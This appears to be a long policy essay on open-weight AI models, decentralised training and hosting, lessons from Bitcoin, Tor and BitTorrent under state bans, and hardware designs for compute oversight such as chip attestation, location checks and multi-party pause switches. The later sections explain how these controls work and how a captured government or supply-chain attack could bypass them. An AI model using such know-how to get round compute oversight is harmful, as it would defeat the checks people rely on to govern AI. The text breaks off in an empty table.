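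By late November 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points on Artificial Analysis' index. Google DeepMind lists 59 for its own Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, on a slightly earlier version of the index. Google has since released a model that scores a little higher than Carbon, so the gap is at least 13 points. It was 6 points in April, but Artificial Analysis has changed the tests since then, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three points below Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the model that Anthropic switched off in June.

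### An alternative for users refused service

In the best-documented case of a refused user turning to an open model, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July after Claude's safeguards blocked its analysis of a break-in. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June had a similar option. Five days into the shutdown, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb used, compared with 60 for Fable 5. Switching to GLM-5.2 meant going back to roughly the level of GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Most customers didn't need to switch because other closed models were still on sale.

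People who don't own suitable hardware need a company to host the model for them. Artificial Analysis lists 19 hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3, so a customer refused by one host has many others to try. But it lists only the developer as a host for Tencent's Hy4 and Mistral Large 4. Publishing those weights does little to protect small customers until somebody else hosts them. Hosts also differ enough in how well they run the same model that Artificial Analysis has launched an index of the differences.

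Several hosts, including Databricks and Modal, are American, and the US government could order them to drop a Chinese model. Distribution is also vulnerable because most developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, which Nvidia arranged to buy this year. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who run their own models need chips. But the purchase puts the main library of open models under the company that already dominates AI chips, and a single order or policy change could remove a model from it. Existing copies would keep working, and their owners could share them by other means.

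Running the largest models privately has become expensive. Llama 3.1 needed one server with eight chips, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights fill

$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}\times 4}{8} = 1.4\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour they would cost about $1,150 a day to rent. A bank can afford that, but a local newspaper that has lost its AI supplier probably can't.

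Small models are the better option for the newspaper. Willison noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs less than 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card. On the newer version of the index, the gap is wider: the same Qwen model scores 20 and GLM-5.3 scores 32, though GLM has also improved. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, which is fast enough for many ordinary uses.

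Decentralised networks may have a more realistic role in running open models than in training. Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly told The Defiant that coordinating scattered machines requires too much bandwidth for frontier work, and that a loose group of contributors can't match the labs' expensive datasets. He therefore sees crypto's role as running existing open models, as the app Venice already does with DeepSeek's. He sees decentralisation only as a means to "self-sovereignty and censorship resistance".

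NEAR, Illia Polosukhin's project, runs models inside secure enclaves, parts of a chip that keep the machine's owner from reading the data. Polosukhin estimates that this requires a few percent extra computation, far less than having many machines repeat the same calculation to check one another. Users have to trust the company that made the chip. Such a network could serve people whom every ordinary host has refused, if someone has published a good model for it to run.

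### A limit on prices

Open models compete on price because any host can sell them without paying to train them. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which draws on users' votes, while costing 40% less. Cost per task is a better measure than price per word because some models write far more than others to reach the same answer. In Artificial Analysis' tests, an average task cost $1.80 with Opus 4.8. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives $2.75 for Fable 5, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $0.47 for GLM-5.2.

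A lab can charge at most the open model's price plus what the customer thinks the closed model's extra quality is worth. A customer who paid for Fable 5 when Kimi K3 was available must therefore have valued the difference at $1.80 or more per task. Many customers evidently value it that highly. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and they prefer Fable for their own work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

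These figures show that something caps prices, but not that open models do. GPT-5.6 Sol costs only nine cents more per task than Kimi K3, and OpenAI was already selling it when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could also be keeping prices down. Better evidence would be a lab cutting its prices soon after a strong open release, with larger cuts for tasks the open model does well.

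### Use before and after the June shutdown

A model can limit prices only if customers would switch to it, and use is harder to measure than capability. Download counts are a poor guide because one download may serve a million people or sit unused on a disk, and outsiders can't tell which. Companies that host open models, however, can count the tokens they process. Fireworks, one of the larger hosts, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface for developers at the end of March. These figures show that businesses use open models on a large scale, but not that Fireworks had overtaken OpenAI, since they are almost five months apart in a fast-growing market.

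It is much less clear that the shutdown sent customers to open models. The immediate reaction The Defiant recorded was in token prices. Bittensor's token rose about 39% in the days after the order, then lost most of the gain and ended the week 11% higher. Venice's token rose only 2%, even though Venice sells access to open models and so had the most to gain from customers looking for one. These price changes reflect traders' bets on future demand and don't measure actual use.

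Jake Brukhman of CoinFund said there was "a ton of demand for global permissionless AI", but he supported this with the benchmark scores of Chinese models, which measure quality rather than demand. The article also cites NEAR's growing revenue, but that revenue came from a service for moving assets between blockchains. The Fireworks figure is also inconclusive, because Kimi K3 and other strong open models came out after the shutdown, and customers would have had good reasons to try them even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

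Daily figures from hosts for June could show whether customers moved because of the shutdown. If they did, use of open models should have jumped on 13 June and fallen back at least partly after 30 June, when Commerce lifted the order. A lasting increase among businesses outside the United States would be especially informative, because the order was meant to exclude them.

### A few publishers, most of them Chinese

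Seven of the twelve open models in Artificial Analysis' November comparison come from Chinese companies, including the top four. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 46 points, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 35. Without Moonshot, the best open model would trail Gemini 4 Carbon by 24 points instead of 13. The best American open model, from Thinking Machines, scored 31, and the best European one, from Mistral, scored 26.

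Some companies that publish weights have already withheld their best models. Meta's Llama models once led the field, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba published the weights of the small Qwen 3.8 but not those of the much larger Qwen3-Max. Publishing is a business decision that a company can reverse, and it has more reason to do so once rival hosts are selling its model. If every company stopped publishing today, people would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months within a year.

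Governments can also reduce the supply of open models. Beijing has authority over most of the leading publishers and could forbid them to release weights. Washington has no such authority over Moonshot, but it influences how much computing power Moonshot can get. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the November export rule, a Chinese company may rent up to about 750 H100s from a foreign data centre, and at the realistic speed used earlier, they would need about seven months to do that much training. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, so training a model that size would probably take much longer. The export controls are aimed at Chinese AI, but they also restrict the supply of open models to everyone else, including Americans whom American companies refuse to serve.

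In 2026, the American government restricted closed models at home but largely left open ones alone. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for their hacking abilities but reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That may change if open models approach the abilities that led the Commerce Department to act against Fable 5.

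Publishers of open models also depend on the closed labs. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier lab makes an advance and the others work out how it did so, sometimes by distillation. Restrictions like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers might slow the others down. If so, open models would fall further behind just as the leading labs became more selective about whom they serve.

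### A limit on the holder of the strongest system

Open weights are weakest as a check on a lab or government that wants to overpower others. A lag of a few months might not matter if progress is steady. But under the earlier formula for accelerating growth, one month before the formula's limit, the leader is five times as capable as a follower four months behind and nine times as capable as one eight months behind. The published comparisons also leave out unreleased systems, which a would-be usurper would be most likely to use.

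Even if an open model were as good as the best closed one, the closed model's lab would still have an advantage over the open model's users, because it would have the chips to run far more copies.

The Decentralization Research Center would object that this sets the wrong goal. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, describes nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, drawing on 36 interviews with people who build or study them. It finds that the alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier", and that most of them lie outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems. The market data support this view on prices and on users who are refused service. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives the example of a programmer who wants to understand and check all of the code, and so may prefer a weaker model that needs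 close supervision.

But their finding doesn't apply to the third test, because only relative strength matters in a coup or a large cyberattack. Vance-Law and Bligen themselves conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Thirty working systems show that alternatives can exist, but not that many people rely on them.

### What distributed training adds

For now, distributed training does worse than open weights on all three tests. Covenant-72B, a model trained this way, is roughly level with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scores 113 on Epoch AI's index. The original GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.6 scores 152. No customer refused by a lab would choose Covenant-72B over Kimi, and no lab has to lower its prices because of it. Nor does it offer any protection against the holder of the strongest system. In principle a much larger network could, and its members would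 own some of the chips as well as the weights.

If companies stopped publishing weights, the compute figures would be more encouraging for networks than the scores. Kimi K2.5 used only about 12 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, and its final run would cost roughly $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the difference in quality must come from data, algorithms and the training that follows the main run, and a network can't get these just by adding machines.

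A group of known institutions might find them easier to supply. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that supports open AI, has a joint training effort called Project Tapestry. Ten members could split the $8 million, and they could also contribute researchers and data, which strangers on a permissionless network seldom do. If the members agreed in advance to publish the weights, no single member could later decide to keep the model closed. The members would still have addresses and bank accounts and be subject to governments, so a state that wanted to stop the project could find them. The project would need members in several countries to survive a ban in one.

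## Natural experiments: Bitcoin mining, Tor and BitTorrent under state pressure

Much of the world's Bitcoin mining took place in China when the government banned it in 2021. Bitcoin survived because miners took their machines abroad or hid them. Researchers have no attack on a decentralised AI network to study, so the ban and the campaigns against Tor and BitTorrent have to serve as natural experiments. Nobody designed them as tests, but researchers could measure what changed after the state acted.

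### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Its record of payments grows by one block about every ten minutes. To add a block, a miner has to guess a number. The guess is correct if a standard formula, applied to the number and the block's contents, gives a result below a set target. The winner receives new coins and fees. The network's total guessing speed is its hashrate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

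According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s. Daily figures are noisy because analysts infer them from how quickly miners happen to find blocks. Ju, Kumar and colleagues put the fall from peak to trough at 51% in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025).

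The recovery followed from the way Bitcoin pays miners. The network adjusts the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks to keep blocks ten minutes apart, so the total reward $R$ per day hardly depends on how many machines are running. A miner with hashrate $h$ in a network with total hashrate $H$ earns, on average,

$$R\,\frac{h}{H}.$$

After a 51% fall in the hashrate $H$, each remaining machine earns about twice as much. As *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains, a ban in one country therefore raises the return on mining everywhere else, and the hashrate should recover unless the ban permanently lowers Bitcoin's price.

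Trucks carried mining machines across the border into Kazakhstan, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). The miners had escaped another government's ban, but they now depended on Kazakhstan's electricity grid. By August 2021 Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's hashrate and the United States had 35%. Kazakhstan then suffered power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, and its share fell to 13% by January 2022.

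China's reported hashrate fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners never stopped and at first hid their location with foreign proxy services. Its figures come from a few mining pools that together covered only about a third of the network, so the exact share is uncertain.

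More recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts China at 145 EH/s in late 2025, or 14% of the world total. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) shows a fall to 115 EH/s, or 12%, by the third quarter of 2026. ForkLog reports that experts linked part of the decline to raids on miners in Xinjiang in December. Five years after the ban, China was still the world's third-largest mining country, but renewed enforcement seems to have reduced its mining somewhat.

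Venezuela reaffirmed its own mining ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot cites a specialist who believes the state runs most of the country's mining and enforces the ban against private miners on the residential grid. If so, the ban mainly reserved computing power for the government rather than reducing its use, which is close to what decentralists fear for AI.

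### A few pools choose the payments

A single machine might wait years to win a block, so most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares the rewards. The pool's operator usually decides which payments go into its blocks, so control over which payments are included can be far more concentrated than ownership of the machines. *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) records that Chinese-managed pools grew from 42% to 77% of the hashrate between January 2015 and January 2018, though some of their members' machines were in other countries.

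The largest pool is now Foundry USA, with about 27% of the hashrate in a 2026 count by Hashrate Index, followed by AntPool with 21% and F2Pool with 16%. These figures may understate the concentration. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025) noticed that several smaller pools send their miners nearly the same list of payments as AntPool, and probably pass on its work under their own names. Counting these pools together with AntPool, b10c found that six operators were choosing the payments in over 95% of blocks, compared with less than 65% for the six largest pools in May 2017.

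Some pools have used this power to enforce American sanctions. In May 2021 the American company Marathon said its pool would leave out payments involving sanctioned addresses. It dropped the policy after 25 days, following an outcry from Bitcoin users (The Block, *Marathon says its mining pool will stop censoring transactions*). F2Pool's founder confirmed in 2023 that his pool was running a similar filter, and later switched it off. *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks* (b10c, January 2025) reported that nine more F2Pool blocks were missing sanctioned payments, which suggested the filter was back. Other pools included all the missing payments soon afterwards.

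If pools with a fraction $f$ of the hashrate leave a payment out, and it offers a high enough fee, it waits on average

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

blocks. With F2Pool's 16% that is 12 minutes instead of 10. Even if pools with 95% of the hashrate filtered it, the payment would go through in a little over three hours. But pools with more than half the hashrate could go further and refuse to build on any block that contained the payment, which would shut it out completely. Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool have 64% between them. Miners can move to another pool within minutes, and some would probably do so in protest, as long as an uncooperative pool was still operating.

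### Tor and its unlisted entrances

Tor hides which websites a person visits by sending traffic through three volunteer servers, called relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. The list of relays is public because the software needs it to choose a route. A government can therefore download the list and order internet providers to block every address on it. To get around such blocks, Tor keeps some entry points, called bridges, off the public list.

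China has blocked Tor's public relays since 2009, so users there have turned to bridges, which China also tries to block. *How China Is Blocking Tor* (2012) found that China had blocked published bridges that used a disguise called obfsproxy, while other obfsproxy bridges escaped detection. The number of Chinese bridge users jumped whenever the blocking system failed, so lack of interest did not explain the low numbers at other times.

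Some bridges come built into the Tor Browser, where a censor can read their addresses. *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies* (2016) found that China blocked these but not the bridges listed only in Orbot, an Android app, apparently because the censors weren't checking Orbot's list. *Detecting Censor Detection* (2017) then tested the built-in bridges every 20 minutes for a year. At first China took up to 35 days after a release to block new ones. Around October 2016 it began blocking them before their release, presumably after finding the addresses in the developers' public work.

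Russian internet providers began blocking Tor in December 2021, according to *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (2024). The Tor Project estimated at the time that Russia had more than 300,000 daily users, about 15% of the worldwide total. Tor can't count users directly, so it estimates their number from requests for its list of relays. Providers enforced the block unevenly, and many Russians switched to bridges or to a newer system called Snowflake. Tor has far fewer users in China than in Russia, even though China has many more internet users.

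Snowflake replaces a small set of bridges with many temporary ones. Volunteers run a browser extension or an app, and a central server, the broker, matches each censored user with a volunteer's machine. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a censor could learn from the broker by posing as ordinary users, and collected over 21,000 addresses in 48 days. Blocking these one by one would have little lasting effect, because volunteers keep leaving and new ones keep joining.

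Blocking whole networks works much better. The volunteers' machines were on nearly 1,000 networks, mostly home internet providers, and the busiest 1% of these networks had more than 30% of the machines. Blocking those ten or so networks would cut off none of the world's 100 most popular websites and only about 2.5% of the top million. Chen and colleagues have helped Snowflake's developers add defences, but the result shows that a system with 100,000 volunteers may depend heavily on ten companies.

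Tor also has nine servers, called directory authorities, that regularly agree on the list of relays. Tor's software accepts a list only if a majority of them have signed it. An attacker who seized five could therefore control which relays people use, and one who switched off five would leave the software without a usable list within a day or so. Trusted volunteers run these servers in several Western countries. China can block them but can't seize them, and no Western government has tried to take over a majority.

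### BitTorrent and the sites that index it

BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, which people download from one another instead of from a central server. A small description of the file includes a fingerprint of each piece, so a downloader can detect a fake piece immediately. The early system used servers called trackers to connect people who wanted the same file, but since 2005 the participants' own computers have been able to do that. Users still have to find the description, and most find it on an index site such as The Pirate Bay.

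Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay in May 2006, and it was back within days. A court convicted four of the men behind it in 2009. After another raid in December 2014, it was offline for about seven weeks. By then the site stored only short links, and one user had packed its whole index into a file of about 90 megabytes, so the site was easy to copy. But another index site, isoHunt, closed in 2013 under a legal settlement, and KickassTorrents disappeared in 2016 after police in Poland arrested its alleged owner. None of this affected the BitTorrent protocol, which has no owner to arrest and is also used for legal files.

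Site blocking has had mixed effects on users. In *Baywatch*, Poort, Leenheer and colleagues (2014) used surveys and BitTorrent monitoring to study the Dutch block on The Pirate Bay, and found no lasting fall in the share of people downloading illegally. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared three rounds of blocking in Britain. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and did not use legal services more. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy became inconvenient enough for some people to give it up, and affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12%.

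Suing users can have a larger effect, at least for a while. Anyone sharing a file can see the internet addresses of the others, and in April 2009 a Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to learn the names behind them. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and Music Sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months while music sales rose by 36%. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because few people were prosecuted and users stopped believing the threat.

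### Surviving abroad and disappearing at home

A network can survive worldwide while most people in one country lose easy access to it. If Russia had cut off all its Tor users in 2021, Tor would still have kept 85% of its users. Decentralists who promise that people will still have access to AI are making a promise about each country, because a network that thrives elsewhere is little help to someone in a country that bans it.

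The skill needed to use a network also matters. The people who kept using Tor or mining Bitcoin in China were determined and technically able. A government that wants to stop dissidents may think it has failed if such people carry on, but one that only wants to keep a technology out of ordinary businesses and homes will be satisfied.

Even when governments can't stop a network itself, they and private companies can put pressure on identifiable people and organizations that help run it, such as hosting companies. *Analyzing Trends in Tor* (2022) found that relays hosted by the German company Hetzner together had a 19% chance of being a user's entry point, and those hosted by the French company OVH had a 12% chance. In November 2022, Hetzner shut down the machines it hosted that were helping to run Solana, a blockchain whose participants put up its tokens as a deposit instead of making guesses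 as Bitcoin miners do. Participants with nearly a fifth of the deposits went offline that day. Hetzner was enforcing its own terms of service, not a government ban.

According to Ju and colleagues, Solana's decentralisation recovered in about 49 days, whereas Bitcoin's took over six months after China's mining ban. They measure decentralisation by entropy, which is higher when more parties produce blocks in more equal shares. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equal parties. Bitcoin's entropy was roughly 3.7 bits, and the ban lowered it by about 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum's, which is like going from 13 equal parties to 11.

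Ju and colleagues attribute the different recovery times to how easily participants could move their resources. A token can move to another host within hours. A Bitcoin machine is heavy and can do only one kind of calculation, so its owner has to ship it or scrap it. Ethereum at that time ran on general-purpose GPUs, which fall in between. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since it comes from three shocks to blockchains that differ in many other ways.

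### Which network AI resembles

The answer is different for training and for inference.

| | Bitcoin mining | Tor | BitTorrent | AI training | AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Gigawatts | Ordinary servers | Home computers | Megawatts or more at the frontier | One computer to several servers |
| Scarce hardware | Mining chips | None | None | Data-centre chips | None for small models |
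| Bandwidth | Very low | High for relays | High while copying | High throughout | Low |
| Steady participation | Any amount of hashrate will do | Relays must stay up | One complete copy must be online | Weeks or months | Only while answering |
| Checking contributions | One quick calculation | Difficult, since spying leaves no trace | Fingerprint of each piece | Costly and approximate | Repeated work or secure chips |
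| Copying the product | Copied records lack the hashrate that protects them | Nothing to copy | Easy | Easy once weights exist | Answers are easy to copy |

A finished model is a file, and people have already distributed models over BitTorrent. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had shared the weights over BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove them but couldn't recall the copies. That September the French company Mistral published its first model by posting a BitTorrent link. The fingerprints BitTorrent uses to detect fake pieces of a film work equally well for a model, so downloaders don't need to trust the strangers who supply the pieces.

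The small Qwen model that fits on a gaming card takes about 19 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, takes

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{12}\times 8}{100\times10^{6}} = 112{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or 31 hours. If everyone who had a copy passed it to one more person every 31 hours, one copy would become more than a thousand in 13 days. BitTorrent would be faster, because people start sharing pieces before they have the whole file. If a government closed Hugging Face, though, many casual users would lose track of the models, as they did with films.

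Models can be shared like films, but unlike films, they become outdated within months. The largest models also need several servers to run, so a person may be able to store a model but not use it.

People without such servers depend on a host. A decentralised host has the same weakness as Tor, because users have to find a machine that will run their requests, and a censor can pose as a user, collect the machines' addresses and block them. Running a small model at home avoids this because the requests never leave the house.

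A long training run is more like mining, because it needs specialised chips, a lot of electricity and owners who expect payment, all for months. But after Bitcoin lost half its hashrate and adjusted the difficulty, it processed payments as before, whereas a training run that permanently loses half its computing power takes about twice as long. China's ban doubled the remaining miners' earnings without harming what they produced. A ban on training would harm the model itself, because the longer the delay, the further behind the frontier the model would be when it was finished.

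Participants in a banned training run could save the unfinished weights to a file and continue elsewhere. The state would have to keep suppressing the machines used for training to prevent the model's completion.

Training contributions are also harder to check. At 940 EH/s, Bitcoin's miners make about $6\times10^{23}$ guesses for each block, and anyone can verify the winning one with a single calculation. There is no comparably quick check for a model update. Tests like those in the Covenant-72B run take significant computing power and could miss a subtle attempt to damage the model. A hostile government could therefore join a permissionless training network and sabotage it, whereas one that joined Bitcoin mining with a small share of the hashrate would mostly be helping to run the network.

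Electricity use might not reveal the participants, because no single building would stand out. By the earlier estimate, a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,600 eight-chip servers, each at its own site. The network would draw about 22 megawatts in total, but each server would draw only up to about 14 kilowatts, as much as four modern Bitcoin mining machines. Chinese miners have hidden larger loads than that in small, scattered sites.

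The chips are a more serious weakness. China's miners already owned their machines and could legally take them to a country that welcomed them. An owner of advanced AI chips may need an American licence to move them across a border, and replacements would have to come from the same few companies. AI chips can do many kinds of work, which should help a network recover, by the reasoning of Ju and colleagues. But it also makes a ban easier for owners to obey. A Bitcoin machine is worthless to anyone who obeys a ban on mining, whereas the owner of eight B200s can stop training the forbidden model and quickly rent them to a bank. Bitcoin mining companies are already making a similar choice without a ban. Philpot counts more than $70 billion in announced contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

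### The networks that are missing

Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent are the usual examples because they survived. They can show how a network might withstand a state, but not how often networks do. Estimating that would require a count of all the distributed networks that governments or courts have attacked, including those that closed before many people had heard of them.

Napster was among the ones that failed. It let people share music from their own computers, and had tens of millions of users at its peak in early 2001. The music was on users' machines, but the index was on the company's servers. Record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs out of the system, and the service shut down in July 2001. People still had the music on their disks, but they could no longer find one another through Napster. BitTorrent's later designers learned from this, so decentralists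 can fairly argue that the survivors are better designed and not just luckier. But the Pluralis training run described earlier relied on one company's admission service and machines, which made it more like Napster than BitTorrent in this respect.

The surviving networks also had support from some governments, or at least indifference. Several American states welcomed Bitcoin miners while China was expelling them. The US government has paid for much of Tor's development. BitTorrent's main opponents were film and music companies, and few governments would spend much to protect those companies. China and the United States have never jointly tried to destroy any of these networks. They might try to destroy a network that both believed could train a dangerous model, and none of the three cases shows what would happen then.

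## Designs for compute oversight that resists capture

Spreading compute over many owners is one protection against the people who oversee AI. Another is to design oversight that gives them less power. A law can narrow a regulator's powers, and engineers have proposed chips whose rules no single government could change. Legal limits on officials have a long and mixed record. The chips exist only as designs, so they haven't been tested against a determined government.

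### Five safeguards and the abuses they address

One of the five safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose for compute governance is to exclude small-scale computing and chips that aren't made for AI. This guards against general surveillance, since a government that could inspect every computer could read nearly everything its citizens write. It sacrifices little safety as long as frontier training needs data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. But people might eventually train powerful models on linked gaming cards, which over half the machines in the Pluralis run already used. If decentralised training succeeds, governments will have more reason to monitor home computers, so advocates of decentralised AI could weaken the safeguard that best protects ordinary users.

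Privacy protections address a narrower abuse, in which officials use safety reports to spy on customers or let a laboratory's secrets reach its rivals. Cloud companies can often recognise a large training run from their billing records without reading the customer's data, and they can limit identity checks to the largest buyers.

Sastry and colleagues would also reserve compute controls for harms that governments have to prevent in advance. Otherwise officials could block lawful work on suspicion alone. A company whose hiring software discriminates can compensate people afterwards, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. This limit is weak because somebody has to decide which harms are serious enough. They include risks to national security, and the Pentagon invoked national security against Anthropic.

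Reviews at least once a year are meant to stop a control from outlasting its purpose. But BIS has revised its chip rules nearly every year and has mostly extended them. A review is a weak safeguard against mission creep if the agency that holds the power conducts it.

The last safeguard is to bind the regulator by law and procedure, which makes it harder for it to grant favours or punish critics in private. A statute could limit which companies the regulator may control and what information it may demand. Sastry and colleagues also suggest public comment on new rules, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors, court review and public reports. American export controls lack some of these protections. BIS can skip public comment, and its June order to Anthropic was a private letter.

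### How a chip could prove one fact

Technology might reduce how much a regulator needs to see. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the regulator could receive only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. The chip would have to produce a trustworthy report about itself, which engineers call attestation.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts needed for such oversight. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, has a valid cryptographic signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. The chip then signs a report on the software it is running. For a regulator, the chip could run an agreed program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't alter.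 The program would count the operations in a training run, compare the total with 10^26 and sign only the result of that comparison.

Ansari reports that the existing system doesn't yet cover many chips working together, which frontier training requires. In a different method, the developer would save copies of the model during training and give the regulator a short fingerprint of each. Inspectors would later choose a few stretches of training at random and repeat them to see whether the results matched. They could do this on a cluster that both sides trust, so the developer needn't hand over the weights.

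One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a regulator who can keep asking new questions can learn a great deal. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million ($2^{20}$). Even a single question can be improper. A system that can prove a model wasn't trained on stolen medical records could also prove that it wasn't trained on banned newspapers.

A location check asks for less. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay $t$. Since no signal travels faster than light, at speed $c$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server satisfies

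$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}.$$

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so an answer that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip isn't in mainland China. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip might be far away or the connection might be bad. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

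A location check can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet. This also makes it one of the less intrusive proposals. But if the chip stops working whenever it fails the check, the check becomes an off-switch.

### Rules that no single party can change

The danger of improper questions depends on who can change them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that would divide the power to change the questions. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

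The design pairs an AI chip with a guarantee processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data going in or out, counts the chip's operations, and checks each job against a stored set of rules. A rule might forbid training above a compute threshold unless the model has passed certain safety tests. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider both retrofitting existing hardware and building the parts into new chips.

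*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would resist capture by accepting new rules or firmware only if all the parties to an agreement, or a large fraction of them, had signed the change. Countries falling behind in AI would keep some say over how AI is used, and most compute might need no tracking or inspection. But the devices couldn't enforce everything, because many malicious uses look like ordinary work at the level of the chip.

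The signatures only restrain a government that follows the procedure. A government with authority over the chip designer could secretly order a way to bypass them. Ansari considers such a supply-chain attack more serious than tampering with individual chips, since one change to the design would affect every chip made from it. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can check its logic. The other parties would also have to take apart random samples to confirm that the chips match the published design.

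### Approval by several bodies

Vitalik Buterin's hardware pause is simpler, because the chips wouldn't have to check what they were being used for. In his January 2025 essay on d/acc, he suggested fitting industrial-scale AI hardware with a small trusted chip that would let it keep running only if three international bodies, at least one without military ties, signed an approval every week. He meant the pause for an emergency in which legal liability wasn't enough. He thought that cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two might give people time to prepare.

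Each approval would apply to every machine, so the bodies could stop all the hardware or none of it. A captured body couldn't switch off a critic's machines and spare a favoured company's. This removes the most tempting abuse, but it also makes every mistaken stop extremely damaging.

James Petrie has designed a switch that could enforce such a rule. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each count down a usage allowance and halt an essential part of the chip unless a new signed licence arrived. Ansari puts each circuit at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many of these circuits to keep the chip working.

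The number of approvals determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose three bodies vote on whether to stop the hardware. If there is no danger, each wrongly votes to stop 5% of the time. If the danger is real, each fails to vote to stop in time 20% of the time. Their errors are independent. With two votes needed to stop, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.7\%,$$

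and the chance of a wrongful delay is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 \approx 10\%.$$

A single body would do worse on both measures, at 5% and 20%. The table's last two columns assume that one of the three bodies is captured and always votes the wrong way.

| Votes needed to stop | Wrongful shutdown | Wrongful delay | Wrongful shutdown, one body captured | Wrongful delay, one body captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
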